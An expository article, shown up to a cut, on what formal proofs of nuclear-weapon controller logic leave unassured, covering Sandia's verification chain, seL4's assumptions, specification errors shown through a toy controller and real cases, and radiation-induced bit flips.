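# What formal proof leaves unassured in weapon control logic: specification errors, hardware faults, and the comparison with neural networks

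## What a proof about weapon logic establishes, and on what conditions

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with software tools, to show that a model of a system satisfies stated properties in every state the system can reach. Engineers use it for systems that are small enough to analyse and too dangerous to get wrong, such as the digital controllers inside nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops these controllers for the US Department of Energy, has published outlines of its methods. Even a flawless proof can leave two gaps. The engineers may have proved the wrong property, and the chip may stop behaving as the proof assumes when radiation, a failed part or a fire disturbs it. Both gaps are wider for neural networks, because people can seldom write a complete specification of what a network should do, and faults can corrupt its stored numbers.

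Weapon designers' central demand is that a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. Meeting one of these "always/never" requirements can make the other harder to meet. For example, a device that can do nothing meets the second but fails the first.

The Walske criteria, US safety standards of March 1968, limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the lifetime of a single weapon in normal storage and operation. In an abnormal environment, meaning an accident such as fire, crushing or lightning, the limit is one in a million. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar at the Middlebury Institute, gave the same two figures in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, as the title of Weaver's Sandia paper, *One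 in a Million Given the Accident*, indicates. Both limits apply to the whole weapon, so failures in the controller's logic may account for only part of each.

### Why testing cannot establish "never"

Weaver notes that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation has ever occurred, despite numerous accidents and close calls. This record is weak evidence for a probability as low as one in a billion. NTI's *A Perfect Record* lists a limited pool of data among the obstacles to assessing an event that has never happened. After n independent trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. A hundred thousand weapon lifetimes without a detonation would therefore support a bound of about three in a hundred thousand. A bound of one in a billion would require about three billion failure-free trials under realistic conditions.

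Digital logic is harder to assure by testing than many physical systems. *Formal Methods*, a Sandia report by Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), accepts testing and simulation as sufficient for things like aerodynamics and heat transfer. In such systems a small change in conditions usually makes a small change in the result, so tests at two temperatures are informative about the temperatures between them. Tests of a controller don't support the same inference, because one different bit can send the program down an entirely different path. Engineers also can't test every state, since a controller with 64 bits of memory has up to 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues state in a poster, *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, that testing ensures function but cannot ensure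 the absence of failure.

Proof is a realistic alternative for weapon controllers because they are simple. Sandia engineers have compared them to dishwashers. Armstrong, Evans and colleagues (2019) write in *Dishwashers of Armageddon* that the controllers are distinctive because they must meet many complicated safety, security and reliability requirements while doing a modest job. Most commercial electronics do more complicated jobs under fewer and simpler requirements, and formal methods suit them less well.

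### How a proof covers every state

Two techniques do most of the work. The first is model checking, in which a program takes a finite state machine and a property and searches every state the machine can reach. Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Q*, describe Sandia's main verification toolset and illustrate it with a "secure coffee maker". The machine begins in a state called Ready. A coin moves it to Confirm, and a confirm button moves it on to Brewing. Brewing takes two ticks of a clock, which a variable named brew counts, after which the machine resets the count and goes back to Ready. The user may cancel and return to Confirm, but only while brew is below 2. One property that the designers want is that the machine never sits in Confirm with a finished brew:

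AG ¬(state = confirm ∧ brew = 2)

Here A means "on all paths" and G means "in every state along the path". The simplest kind of model checker starts from Ready, computes every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds no new states. If the forbidden combination is not in the resulting set, the property holds for runs of any length, because no run can leave the set. If the designer had forgotten the condition on cancelling, the search would find the sequence coin, confirm, tick, tick, cancel, which ends in the forbidden state, and the checker would print it as a counterexample. Sandia's tools convert such counterexamples back into test cases for the designers.

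The method scales poorly because when several state machines run in parallel, the number of combined states is roughly the product of their individual numbers. Pollard and colleagues report practical trouble even in fairly small models with more than two or three parallel states, and generated files of many gigabytes. They also write at one point that they use the bounded mode of NuSMV, an open-source checker. Bounded checking on its own covers runs only up to a chosen length, so the claim to cover "every state" holds only if a further argument shows that this length is sufficient.

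The second technique, theorem proving, works on formulas instead of individual states. A proof is a chain of inferences from axioms, and a program checks each inference. For software, the usual building block is a contract on a function. The contract {P} f {Q} means that if condition P holds when function f starts, and f returns, then Q holds afterwards. For example, a function that adds one to a counter satisfies {count < 100} f {count ≤ 100}, and a few lines of algebra prove this for every integer. Sandia uses Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to reduce such contracts to logical formulas that automatic solvers can try to prove.

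A detailed model is a refinement of an abstract one if the abstract model allows every behavior of the detailed model, and perhaps more. Engineers can refine a state by filling it with smaller states, or refine a transition by adding a condition to it, such as a temperature limit. Both changes only remove possibilities or add detail inside existing ones. If the abstract model never does something forbidden, the refined model never does it either, so engineers can prove a "never" property once, on the simplest model where it makes sense, and it will also hold for that model's refinements.

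Refinement preserves "always" requirements less reliably than "never" requirements, because it may drop behaviors, including wanted ones. The contract {P} f {Q} also guarantees nothing about a function that runs forever. Pollard and colleagues therefore claim only that their method preserves safety properties, the "never" kind. A controller that froze at power-up would satisfy all of these properties, but a weapon that fails to work when ordered also violates its requirements. Sandia covers part of this gap with a design rule. *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C* (Pollard 2024) describes software built as one endless loop that waits for messages. The routines that handle each message contain no loops, so they cannot run forever. This rule is sensible, but what it guarantees is argued separately from the refinement proof.

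### From the program to the world

All of this concerns models and programs, whereas the requirement is about detonations. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the standard account of how to connect the two, using the example of a turnstile at the gate of a zoo. The zoo also has an always/never pair of requirements: anyone who has paid should be able to enter, and no one should enter without paying.

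The "never" requirement is that entries must not outnumber coins. The software cannot enforce this directly, because the computer receives no signal when someone enters. It receives one signal when a visitor pushes the barrier and another when a coin drops, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The specification therefore relies on facts about the turnstile that connect these signals to entries. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. If lock and unlock signals alternate properly, no one can push the barrier while it is locked. A hydraulic damper guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. Given these facts, the software can meet the requirement using only the signals. It must keep the barrier locked until coins outnumber pushes, and it must send the lock signal within 760 milliseconds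 once pushes equal coins.

The word "always" is more difficult. The paper notes that no machine could meet the requirement if the word is read strictly, since a queue or a police cordon may keep a paying visitor out. It therefore requires only that the machine itself not prevent entry, which includes unlocking the barrier within 250 milliseconds of payment.

The argument has two steps. Write P for the program, C for the facts about the computer that runs it, S for the specification, E for the facts about the environment and R for the requirement. Then:

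C, P ⊢ S

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The second line appears in this form in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997). Jackson insists that R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else the engineers rely on should be written into E.

If the damper leaks, a second visitor can push through half a second after the first. The software may still satisfy S, and every theorem about it still holds. But E is now false, so the second step no longer establishes R, and someone gets into the zoo without paying.

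For a weapon, R might be that no detonation happens without authorization. A controller cannot detect authorization directly. It has only electrical inputs and outputs, so S might be that it never produces a certain output unless it has received a certain message. R follows from S only with at least two assumptions about the environment: that the message arrives only when a person with authority has sent it, and that nothing except the controller's output can lead to a detonation. A proof about the controller does not make either assumption, or C, any more certain. Jackson points out that programmers can treat a computer as a formal system because engineers have built it so carefully that the manual's description is reliable for practical purposes. But the computer is still a physical object, and C includes the assumption that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it.

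A proof checks both inferences if the engineers formalize both, but often they formalize only the first. The proof takes C and E as given. It also takes R as given, because no tool can compare a written requirement with what people would have wanted had they thought of everything.

### Sandia's chain, link by link

In practice, the first step is a series of smaller steps. The table follows Morris Wright and colleagues' account of firmware (the software built into a device) and the chip it runs on, with details from Pollard and colleagues.

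| Link | Means | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| English system document → system state machine | An analyst's translation | Manual |
| English requirements → logical properties | An analyst's translation | Manual |
| System state machine satisfies the properties | Model checking (NuSMV) | Proof |
| Device state machine refines system state machine | Model checking (NuSMV and MC3, a Sandia tool) | Proof, after a second manual translation |
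| C code refines device state machine | Frama-C and automatic solvers | Proof, given a hand-written map and hand-written contracts |
| Binary refines C code | CompCert compiler | Proof for the compiler; no guarantee for preprocessor, linker or C library |
| Processor and bus design match their specifications | Comparison over all possible behaviors | Proof |
| Other chip components satisfy their requirements | Hand-written assertions, then model checking or random testing | Mixed |
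| Physical chip matches its design | Manufacture and inspection | Outside the proof |

The chain begins with an English text in a Microsoft Word file, which an analyst reads and turns into a state machine in Stateflow, a commercial diagram tool. Software does much of the translating after that. Doing this first step by hand has some merit, because analysts and software engineers find inconsistencies when they read the text closely, and the Sandia process then goes back to the designers. But if a misreading survives this review, the tools check every later stage against it.

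The link between the state machine and the C code is mostly automatic, but the user still has to supply a map that pairs the model's states and observable events with conditions on the program's variables. The user also has to write contracts for every function that touches hardware, and the proof treats these contracts as axioms. Pollard and colleagues concede that this creates an opportunity for specification bugs. They let inputs from hardware take any value within their type, so the theorem holds whatever a sensor or another component sends. But the proof assumes that the program's own variables change only when the program changes them, so the theorem does not cover a flipped bit in one of them.

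The proof also depends on the software that translates state machines into input for NuSMV and Frama-C. That software could contain errors, and Pollard and colleagues trust it largely because its design is simple. In 2024, Pollard reported that the team had proved some parts in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and wanted a full formal proof of refinement.

CompCert's developers proved in Coq that the compiled code refines the C source. When other researchers tested compilers with random programs, they found hundreds of errors in mainstream compilers and none in CompCert's core, a result that Sandia's engineers cite. But the proof does not cover the preprocessor (which assembles the source text), the linker (which joins the compiled pieces and sets their addresses in memory), or the C library (which supplies ready-made routines). Morris Wright and colleagues acknowledge that none of these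 has a corresponding guarantee. Earlier in the same report, they describe the workflow as "an unbroken chain of evidence", which is true only if evidence includes things other than proof.

Sandia has another method for software. Analysts write a detailed functional specification in Coq, then use the Verified Software Toolchain to prove that the C code meets it. The toolchain's rules have been proved sound for CompCert's version of C. This leaves fewer gaps between tools, although the process still starts from a Word document.

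A special-purpose foundry makes the chips with fairly coarse features to resist radiation. For the processor and its main bus, the engineers compare the design with its specification over all behaviors, and much of the work is making sure the specifications are complete. For other components, the full stack of refinements was "yet unwritten" in 2023, so the engineers translate the requirements by hand into assertions about the circuit and check these by model checking or by random testing, which has the usual limits of testing. The program's stated aim is "One Q.E.D.", a single proof from the specification down to the hardware, but in 2022 the link from C code to hardware still consisted of axioms.

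### What the seL4 proofs take as given

Sandia publishes no complete list of its assumptions, but the developers of seL4 do. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart, and it is probably the best-known piece of verified software. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs reach down to the C code and, for some processor types, to the binary. They take the following as correct:

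- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others;
- the management of caches and address-translation buffers;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up;
- the behavior of devices that can write to memory without going through the processor;
- the hardware, which must work as the formal model predicts, free of tampering and within its operating conditions.

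seL4 is ahead of the Sandia workflow on one point. Where its binary verification is available, an automatic tool checks the output of the compiler and linker against the C code, so nobody has to trust either program. The two are in much the same position on hardware. The seL4 developers write that if a cosmic ray randomly changes memory, the predictions of the proof do not apply. The qualifier "within its operating conditions" matters more for a weapon than for a server in a cooled room, because a weapon in a burning aircraft is outside its operating conditions by definition, and the safety goals include a number for that case.

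The seL4 developers reasonably regard their list of assumptions as a strength, because anyone who wants to know whether seL4 can fail need only examine a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of verified C. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote an earlier statement that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. But the list has to be complete, and some assumptions are built into the formal model without being written out.

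They give an example from seL4 itself. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, a team including Murray finished proving that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between separated programs. The team warned that the theorem could miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found one. The kernel failed to clear a small record that ARM processors keep for coordinating access to memory, and one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. This was on the same processor type for which the team had verified the kernel. Every step of the proof was correct, but its model of the hardware left out that record.

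The other example, the row-hammer attack, is closer to the problem of hardware faults. An attacker who repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. Nearly every software proof assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, usually without stating this, because the model defines memory that way. Row-hammer makes the assumption false on real machines, although the theorems still follow from it.

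### Residual risk

If all the premises of a sound proof are true, the requirement holds. A violation of it can therefore happen only where at least one premise is false. Call the unproved premises A₁, A₂ and so on: the hand translation is faithful, the linker made no error, the message arrives only with authorization, memory keeps its contents. Then

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(Aᵢ is false) × P(harm | Aᵢ is false)

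The left side of the inequality is the residual risk, the chance that an unproved premise is false and harm follows. The inequality holds whether or not the premises fail independently. It also shows how demanding the numerical goals are. Suppose the chance that an analyst mistranslated a safety requirement is one in a thousand. To keep the risk from that mistake alone below one in a billion, the chance that it leads to a detonation would have to be below one in a million, and the proof does not help with either probability.

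In an accident, a severe fire can make it nearly certain that the chip no longer behaves as its manual describes, so the first factor for that premise approaches one. Meeting the one-in-a-million goal then depends almost entirely on the second factor, the chance that broken logic, behaving in ways no specification describes, produces the one output that matters and that nothing else in the weapon stops it.

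## How a proved design can meet the wrong specification

A mistake in the specification is present in every copy of the device from the first day, and it can cause harm even if no radiation or fire damages the hardware. The proof remains valid despite the mistake. Engineers can make such a mistake in at least five ways, which can all be shown with an abstract toy controller that resembles no real device.

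It has a single output. The requirement, in English, is that the output may turn on only if the device has accepted a code and has sensed a flight-like condition. The controller keeps one bit of memory, named code, which becomes true when someone enters the right code and false when the session ends. It also has a sensor, whose current reading is the variable flight. The design turns the output on exactly when code and flight are both true. The engineers prove this property:

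AG (output → code ∧ flight)

Under this property, code and flight must both be true whenever the output is on. A state violates it only if the output is on while code or flight is false. Of the four combinations of code and flight, the design turns the output on only in the one where both are true, so no state violates the property.

### An acceptance left over from an earlier session

Suppose the designer forgot to clear the memory at the end of a session. On Monday a technician enters the right code during a test, ends the session and goes home. On Friday the sensor reads "flight" and the output turns on. The proof is still valid, because code is still true. The engineers needed a second property, which nobody thought to write:

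AG (session_end → AX ¬code)

Here AX means "in every state that can come next".

Old memory causes trouble in real controllers too. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* presents disguised and simplified versions of 22 faults from industrial projects, most of them in nuclear-plant control logic. In a railway example, a controller's memory showed a set of points, the movable rails at a junction, at end B. While the controller was offline, staff moved the points by hand to end A. The controller restarted with its old memory during a conflict between two requests, and it kept the points locked after the conflict was over. In a nuclear example, an operator could acknowledge an alarm before it occurred, and the alarm then failed to sound when it should have. The model checker found these faults because somebody had written a property that the old memory violated,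 but nobody had written such a property for the toy example.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined the safety-related software errors found during integration and system testing of two space probes, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process. Roughly half of the faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. The main human cause was a failure to recognize or understand a requirement, and nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a requirement that nobody had identified.

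Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, later studied seven spacecraft after launch. When an anomaly led engineers to change the requirements, they mostly added new ones and rarely corrected old ones. Neither study was about formal proof, but an omission in a requirements document can easily carry over into a formal specification, because the analyst has no text to translate for the missing requirement.

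A program can also have excellent proofs about one part and none about another. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, together with machine-checked proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of its main theorems is that compressing any input smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't show that the program makes data smaller, because a compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it. lean-zip has other proofs about the stages of compression, but none about the module that reads the headers of ZIP files.

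*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports two faults found when a programmer had an AI agent fuzz lean-zip in April 2026. Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. One fault was in the unproved header module, where a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of content made the program request that much memory and crash. The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program. The runtime computed the size of a buffer as 24 + n bytes, and for the largest possible n the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read far more data than the buffer could hold.

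The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code itself. That is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence for the theorems, because Lean rules out most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and a search for crashes does not check whether the output is correct.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that each run across several computers. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code. The equivalent for the toy would be a correct proof about the output that doesn't cover the part that decides whether a code is right.

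### An assumption that removes the dangerous case

Suppose the programmer forgot to require the code, so that the output turns on whenever the sensor reads "flight". The model checker should report a state in which flight is true and code is false. But an analyst studying the device in storage had earlier set the checker to assume that the sensor never reads "flight". If that assumption is still in the file, the output is off in every state the checker examines. The implication then holds everywhere because its left side is never true, which engineers call a vacuous proof.

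The standard defense is a vacuity check, which asks whether the left side can ever be true:

EF output

E means "on some path" and F means "in some state along it". In this case the answer is no, and the analyst looks for the reason. The check takes little effort, so there is little reason not to run it on every implication.

A vacuity check can miss a subtler assumption. Suppose the analyst assumes instead that the sensor reads "flight" only after the device has accepted a code, because operators always work in that order. Under this assumption the output can turn on, so the proof passes the check. But the assumption still excludes the one case in which the faulty device behaves incorrectly, a flight reading without a code.

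Analysts often have good reasons for assumptions like this. In one of Pakonen's nuclear examples, the model rests on the assumption that an operator cannot switch on two control modes at exactly the same time, and the checker still found a fault. In another example, turning a switch takes one channel out of service and sends a signal that should stop anyone from doing the same to the others. The signal arrives one processing cycle late, so an operator who turns the switches at exactly the same moment disables all the channels. If the analyst had assumed that two switches never turn at once, the checker would probably have found no fault.

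### A sensor reading that is not a fact

In the toy specification, "flight" is the name of a sensor reading, and it is easy to forget this because the name describes the world. Suppose the sensor sticks after a hard knock and reads "flight" while the device is on the ground. Someone then enters the right code during maintenance, and the output turns on. Giving the reading and the fact different names exposes the problem:

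Proved: AG (output → code ∧ sensed)

Wanted: AG (output → code ∧ flying)

The second line follows from the first only if AG (sensed → flying) is true. This is an assumption about the environment, like the damper on the zoo turnstile, and no proof about the controller supports it.

Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (2000), in *Developing High Assurance Avionics Systems with the SCR Requirements Method*, turn this separation into a procedure. SCR (Software Cost Reduction) is a method of writing requirements as tables, developed by the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1978 for the A-7 attack aircraft. Their example is a switch that powers up a device when an aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. The engineers first describe the ideal behavior in terms of the aircraft's true altitude, as if the computer could know it perfectly. Next they list the computer's actual inputs, which come from one analog and two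 digital altimeters, each with a signal that indicates whether its reading is valid. Then they specify how to estimate the altitude from these inputs. Last, they add what should happen when hardware fails, such as a warning light that must come on if all three altimeters fail for more than two seconds.

This procedure is useful because somebody has to write down how the readings relate to the altitude, and other people can then question it. An altimeter can still report a wrong altitude and mark it as valid.

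Lutz found a related weakness in the Voyager and Galileo software. In one class of fault, the software omitted an operation it should have performed, often a check that the input data were plausible. The toy could include such a check, such as rejecting a flight reading that began before the device left its storage rack, but the engineers would first have to consider that a sensor might be wrong.

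### A device that never acts

A controller whose output is permanently off satisfies every property given so far. The toy therefore needs an "always" property as well:

AG (code ∧ flight → output)

This is the converse of the original implication. Together, the two properties require the output to be on in every state where code and flight are both true, and off in every other state. The specification is still incomplete because neither property restricts how code and flight get their values. Both properties therefore hold on Friday even when the output turns on because of Monday's code.

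To find devices that get stuck, engineers sometimes check a weaker property, AG EF output, which means that from every reachable state, some sequence of inputs would turn the output on. Pakonen used a property of this form on a nuclear controller and found that rapid back-and-forth commands from an operator could permanently freeze a "done" signal. In another example, a pulse lasting exactly five seconds fed a delay that responded only to signals longer than five seconds, so one of the inputs could never have any effect.

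The weaker property shows only that the device could work after some sequence of inputs, not that it works when someone orders it to. It also fails for a device designed to lock after too many wrong codes. A designer might well want that lock because it makes an unauthorized output less likely, but an enemy or a careless operator could trigger it and disable the device. Someone has to decide which risk is worse before anyone can write the right formula.

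### From English into logic

The toy requirement contains the words "only if". A tired analyst may read them as "if" and write the "always" formula where the "never" formula belongs:

AG (code ∧ flight → output)

A correct design satisfies this formula too, so the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. But the formula would also hold for a device whose output is always on. The mistake may do no harm until someone changes the design years later and relies on the old property to catch errors.

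English tenses can also make a specification ambiguous. "Has sensed a flight-like condition" could mean that the sensor detects one now, or that it has detected one at some time since the device was switched on. The toy specification uses the first meaning. A designer who intended the second would add another bit of memory, which would give old information another way to affect the result.

A formula can also cover slightly less than the sentence it came from. One of Pakonen's requirements is that if a certain value drops below 10, the controller must act. The formula applies when the value is above 10 in one step and below 10 in the next. If the value goes from 11 to 10 to 9, it never moves from above 10 to below 10 in a single step, so the formula doesn't require the controller to act. A proof of this formula would therefore have left out some of the cases that the English sentence covers.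 Checking the formula still revealed a fault, and the original may have been stricter, since Pakonen simplified the examples for publication.

#### The wrong constant in libcrux

A public dispute in February 2026 was about a translation error. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that the library's version of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, never halts abruptly and computes the function defined in the US standard FIPS 203. For the proof, the developers had to restate the standard in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs.

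One step of the standard, called decompression, multiplies a number x by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round, a program adds half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and then discards the remainder. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, the libcrux specification added 1664 instead. That is about half of 3329 and is correct for the neighboring compression function, which divides by 3329. The specification's author had apparently used the same constant for both functions. For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gave 312. The error had been in the file since August 2024.

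For d = 11, the formulas in the specification and the standard differ on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both turn zero into zero. Symbolic Software, a security firm, therefore slightly overstates the disagreement when it says that the two differ on every input for five values of d, including 11.

The libcrux code used the right formula. Nobody had noticed the conflict because the build settings made F* accept the proof linking the code to the specification without checking it. The code and the specification computed different functions, so a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the constant. Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, but a checked proof can succeed against a wrong specification only if the code computes the same wrong function.

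*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports two cases of code being proved against a faulty specification. Both occurred in HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan worked on, with 245,000 lines of verified F* source, parts of which Firefox and Linux use. Twice in nine years, its developers found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. These cases are closer to the danger in a weapon controller than the libcrux constant is, because the proofs were complete and the code was still wrong.

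Bhargavan's post was Cryspen's reply to an earlier set of findings. It does not address the claim about the constant, which Symbolic Software published the same day in response to him. He mainly argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the code it covers, and that reviewers should concentrate on unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, where the remaining bugs tend to appear. Symbolic Software's own evidence largely supports this. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from the firm, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code.

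Bhargavan also writes that not all of the code in libcrux is verified yet and that each part of the library documents what its developers have proved. Symbolic Software has the stronger case about the documentation if its account is accurate, because a status file listed the module as proved correct while the build skipped the proof. Bhargavan announced in the same post that Cryspen was revising its documentation to state the guarantees more precisely.

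Symbolic Software found a second error in the specification, a purer case of mistranslation. ML-KEM encryption has to convert a polynomial from one representation back to another before adding it to other polynomials, and the formal specification left out the conversion. The English comment in the code described the calculation correctly, and the code performed it correctly.

### Damaging the design on purpose

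A good property should fail when the design is bad. Engineers can test this by mutation, making small deliberate changes to a design and rerunning the proof after each one. If the property still holds, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak to exclude it. The table's result columns for the toy controller show, in order, the original property, the version with the arrow reversed, and the original property under the assumption that the sensor never reads "flight".

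| Change to the design | output → code ∧ flight | code ∧ flight → output | Original, assuming no flight reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ignores the code | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Output ignores the sensor | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Output never turns on | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Session end no longer clears the code | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each change in this table makes the device worse, so every "holds" is a warning. The original property correctly fails in the first two rows but still holds for the device that never acts. The mutation check also catches the problematic assumption that the vacuity check missed. If the analyst assumes that a flight reading comes only after an accepted code, a device that ignores the code still satisfies the property, which shows that the proof does not depend on the code test.

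The method in the last row exposes the missing property about old acceptances only because the correct design has a clearing step that engineers can remove. If the designer never thought of clearing the code, the usual mutations, which delete or swap existing parts, won't expose the missing property. No change to the controller will reveal that the sensor can be wrong on the ground. For a larger design, engineers also have to examine many surviving mutations by hand and decide which matter.

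### Running the specification

Someone who knows the equipment but not the logic can still judge whether the specified behavior is right. The SCR tools therefore include a simulator that executes a specification before any program exists. An engineer who simulates two sessions of the toy example in a row might notice that the second begins with the code already accepted.

Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer give some evidence that this works. In one project, engineers at Rockwell used the SCR tools on the specification of a flight guidance system and found 28 errors, many of them serious. (An earlier paper from the same laboratory gives 24.) The engineers found about a third of the 28 while writing the specification in the tables, a third when an automatic checker looked for gaps and contradictions, and a third during simulation.

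A simulation covers only the scenarios someone chooses to run. The railway fault occurred only when a controller went offline, staff moved the points by hand, the controller restarted during a conflict, and the conflict then ended. Pakonen remarks that such features are "not easily thought of when specifying test cases". A model checker finds them without anyone thinking of the sequence, but it needs a property to check.

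### Two specifications of one weapons panel

Another defense is to describe the same behavior twice in different styles and have a program look for conflicts. Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues did this in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998) for a US military control panel that operators use to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch. The contractor's draft specification had 258 variables, and officials expected the finished program to have about 15,000 lines. The specification was unusually precise, giving the values of most outputs as formal assignments detailed enough for programmers to build from. It also contained six safety properties in prose.

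The Naval Research Laboratory researchers first converted the assignments into SCR tables. An automatic check found numerous errors in the contractor's document, including missing cases and undefined variables. The researchers couldn't fix some of these errors because they didn't know the equipment well enough. They then translated the six safety properties into logic, which required help from safety engineers who knew the panel.

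One property was that the panel must not open a certain vent valve unless the pressure difference between weapon and launcher is within safe limits. Whether the specification satisfies this depends on 55 variables defined throughout the document, so a human reader would have little chance of checking it. Using a model checker would also be difficult, because pressures are real numbers and have infinitely many values. But the specification mostly compares pressures with fixed limits, and any two pressures between the same neighboring limits have the same effect on those comparisons. The researchers could therefore make an abstraction of the full specification by replacing each pressure with a label for the interval it falls in. One variable depended on the difference between two pressures, which the labels don't determine, so they let it be true or false at random.

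The model checker Spin took less than 30 seconds to find a sequence of five inputs after which the panel opens the valve at an unsafe pressure. Spin had checked an abstraction, which may include behavior that the full specification does not, so the researchers replayed the sequence in a simulator of the full specification. The violation was real, and the safety engineers confirmed it. Some of the sequences Spin found require several sensors to fail at once, but others are more likely. The whole exercise took slightly more than one person-week.

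If the contractor had written the program and proved that it met the 258-variable specification, the program would have had the same fault. Comparing the specification with six short properties exposed the fault because the properties described the same behavior in a different way. Such comparisons can also reveal mistakes in the properties. Heitmeyer and colleagues cite a hardware project in which model checking found errors in both the design and the properties its designers had stated.

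However, both descriptions of the panel came from the contractor's document, so a hazard the contractor had overlooked would probably be missing from both. The SCR model also rests on the assumption that only one input changes at a time, so such a model could not show the late blocking signal in Pakonen's nuclear example, which matters only when several switches turn at the same moment.

The formula also differs from the English property it translates. The English sentence is about the pressure itself, but the formula requires only that at least one of two sensors reports a safe pressure. If one sensor fails and keeps reporting a safe value, the panel can open the valve at a dangerous pressure without violating the formula. The researchers presumably adopted this version because the safety engineers considered it the sensible meaning for a panel with two sensors. The engineers may well be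 right, but the valve's safety then depends on how often a sensor fails in this way, which model checking cannot determine.

### Hazard analysis, and what remains

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backward. For the toy, engineers would write down "the output turns on without authorization" and list everything that could cause it, such as an old acceptance, a false sensor reading, a stolen code or a fault in the chip. They would then turn each cause into a property to prove or an assumption for someone to justify. This is the most promising way to find both Monday's code and the stuck sensor, because the engineers begin with the harm rather than the formula or the design.

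Lutz similarly advised developers to identify hazards early, concentrate on the interfaces between software and the rest of the system, and write requirements for defensive measures such as checking inputs. She also advised them to encourage informal conversation between teams, because she had found that faults at the interfaces came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them.

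Hazard analysis depends on what the people doing it can imagine, and even careful people miss things. Two independent teams reviewed the requirements document for the A-7 aircraft. The SCR consistency checker later took a few minutes to find 17 missing cases in a revised version, and 57 places where the document allowed two different behaviors in the same situation. Heitmeyer and colleagues found this surprising because the designers had chosen the table format to make such errors obvious. A program can find these errors because they are flaws in the document's form, but no program can detect that a list of hazards omits stolen codes.

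No combination of these checks can prove that a requirement is complete. Vacuity checks, mutation and second specifications compare one formal statement with another, while simulation and hazard analysis compare a formal statement with human judgment. Proving that nothing is missing would require a formal statement of everything people want from the device, and that statement could itself have omissions.

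In one of Pakonen's nuclear examples, a close command could switch on and off indefinitely if the operator kept it active after the equipment had reached its lower limit. A model checker could find the fault even though the logic had about 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states, but the analyst thought to check for oscillation only after a related problem had turned up in a separate research study. The same pattern occurred in several other functions of the plant's control system.

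## How radiation flips bits, and how often

Energetic particles occasionally change stored bits, even in a healthy chip on a desk, which breaks the assumption that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. Engineers call the change a single-event upset when a single particle causes it without lasting damage to the part. Unlike a specification error, an upset affects one device at one moment, and engineers can measure how often upsets happen.

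### From a particle to a wrong value

Most of the particles that flip bits at ground level and in aircraft are neutrons, which cosmic rays produce when they strike the atmosphere. Shielding against them is rarely practical. According to Mobility Engineering's *Single Event Effects in High Altitude Aerospace Sensor Applications*, a neutron with the energy typical at 70,000 feet can pass through three feet of concrete. Traces of uranium and thorium in a chip's packaging also emit alpha particles right next to the silicon, according to the chip manufacturer Microchip.

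A neutron has no electric charge and usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally it hits an atomic nucleus, and charged fragments from the collision knock electrons loose along their path. Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a fragment that loses a million electronvolts frees about 280,000 of them. If enough of this charge collects at a sensitive point in a memory cell, the voltage there changes.

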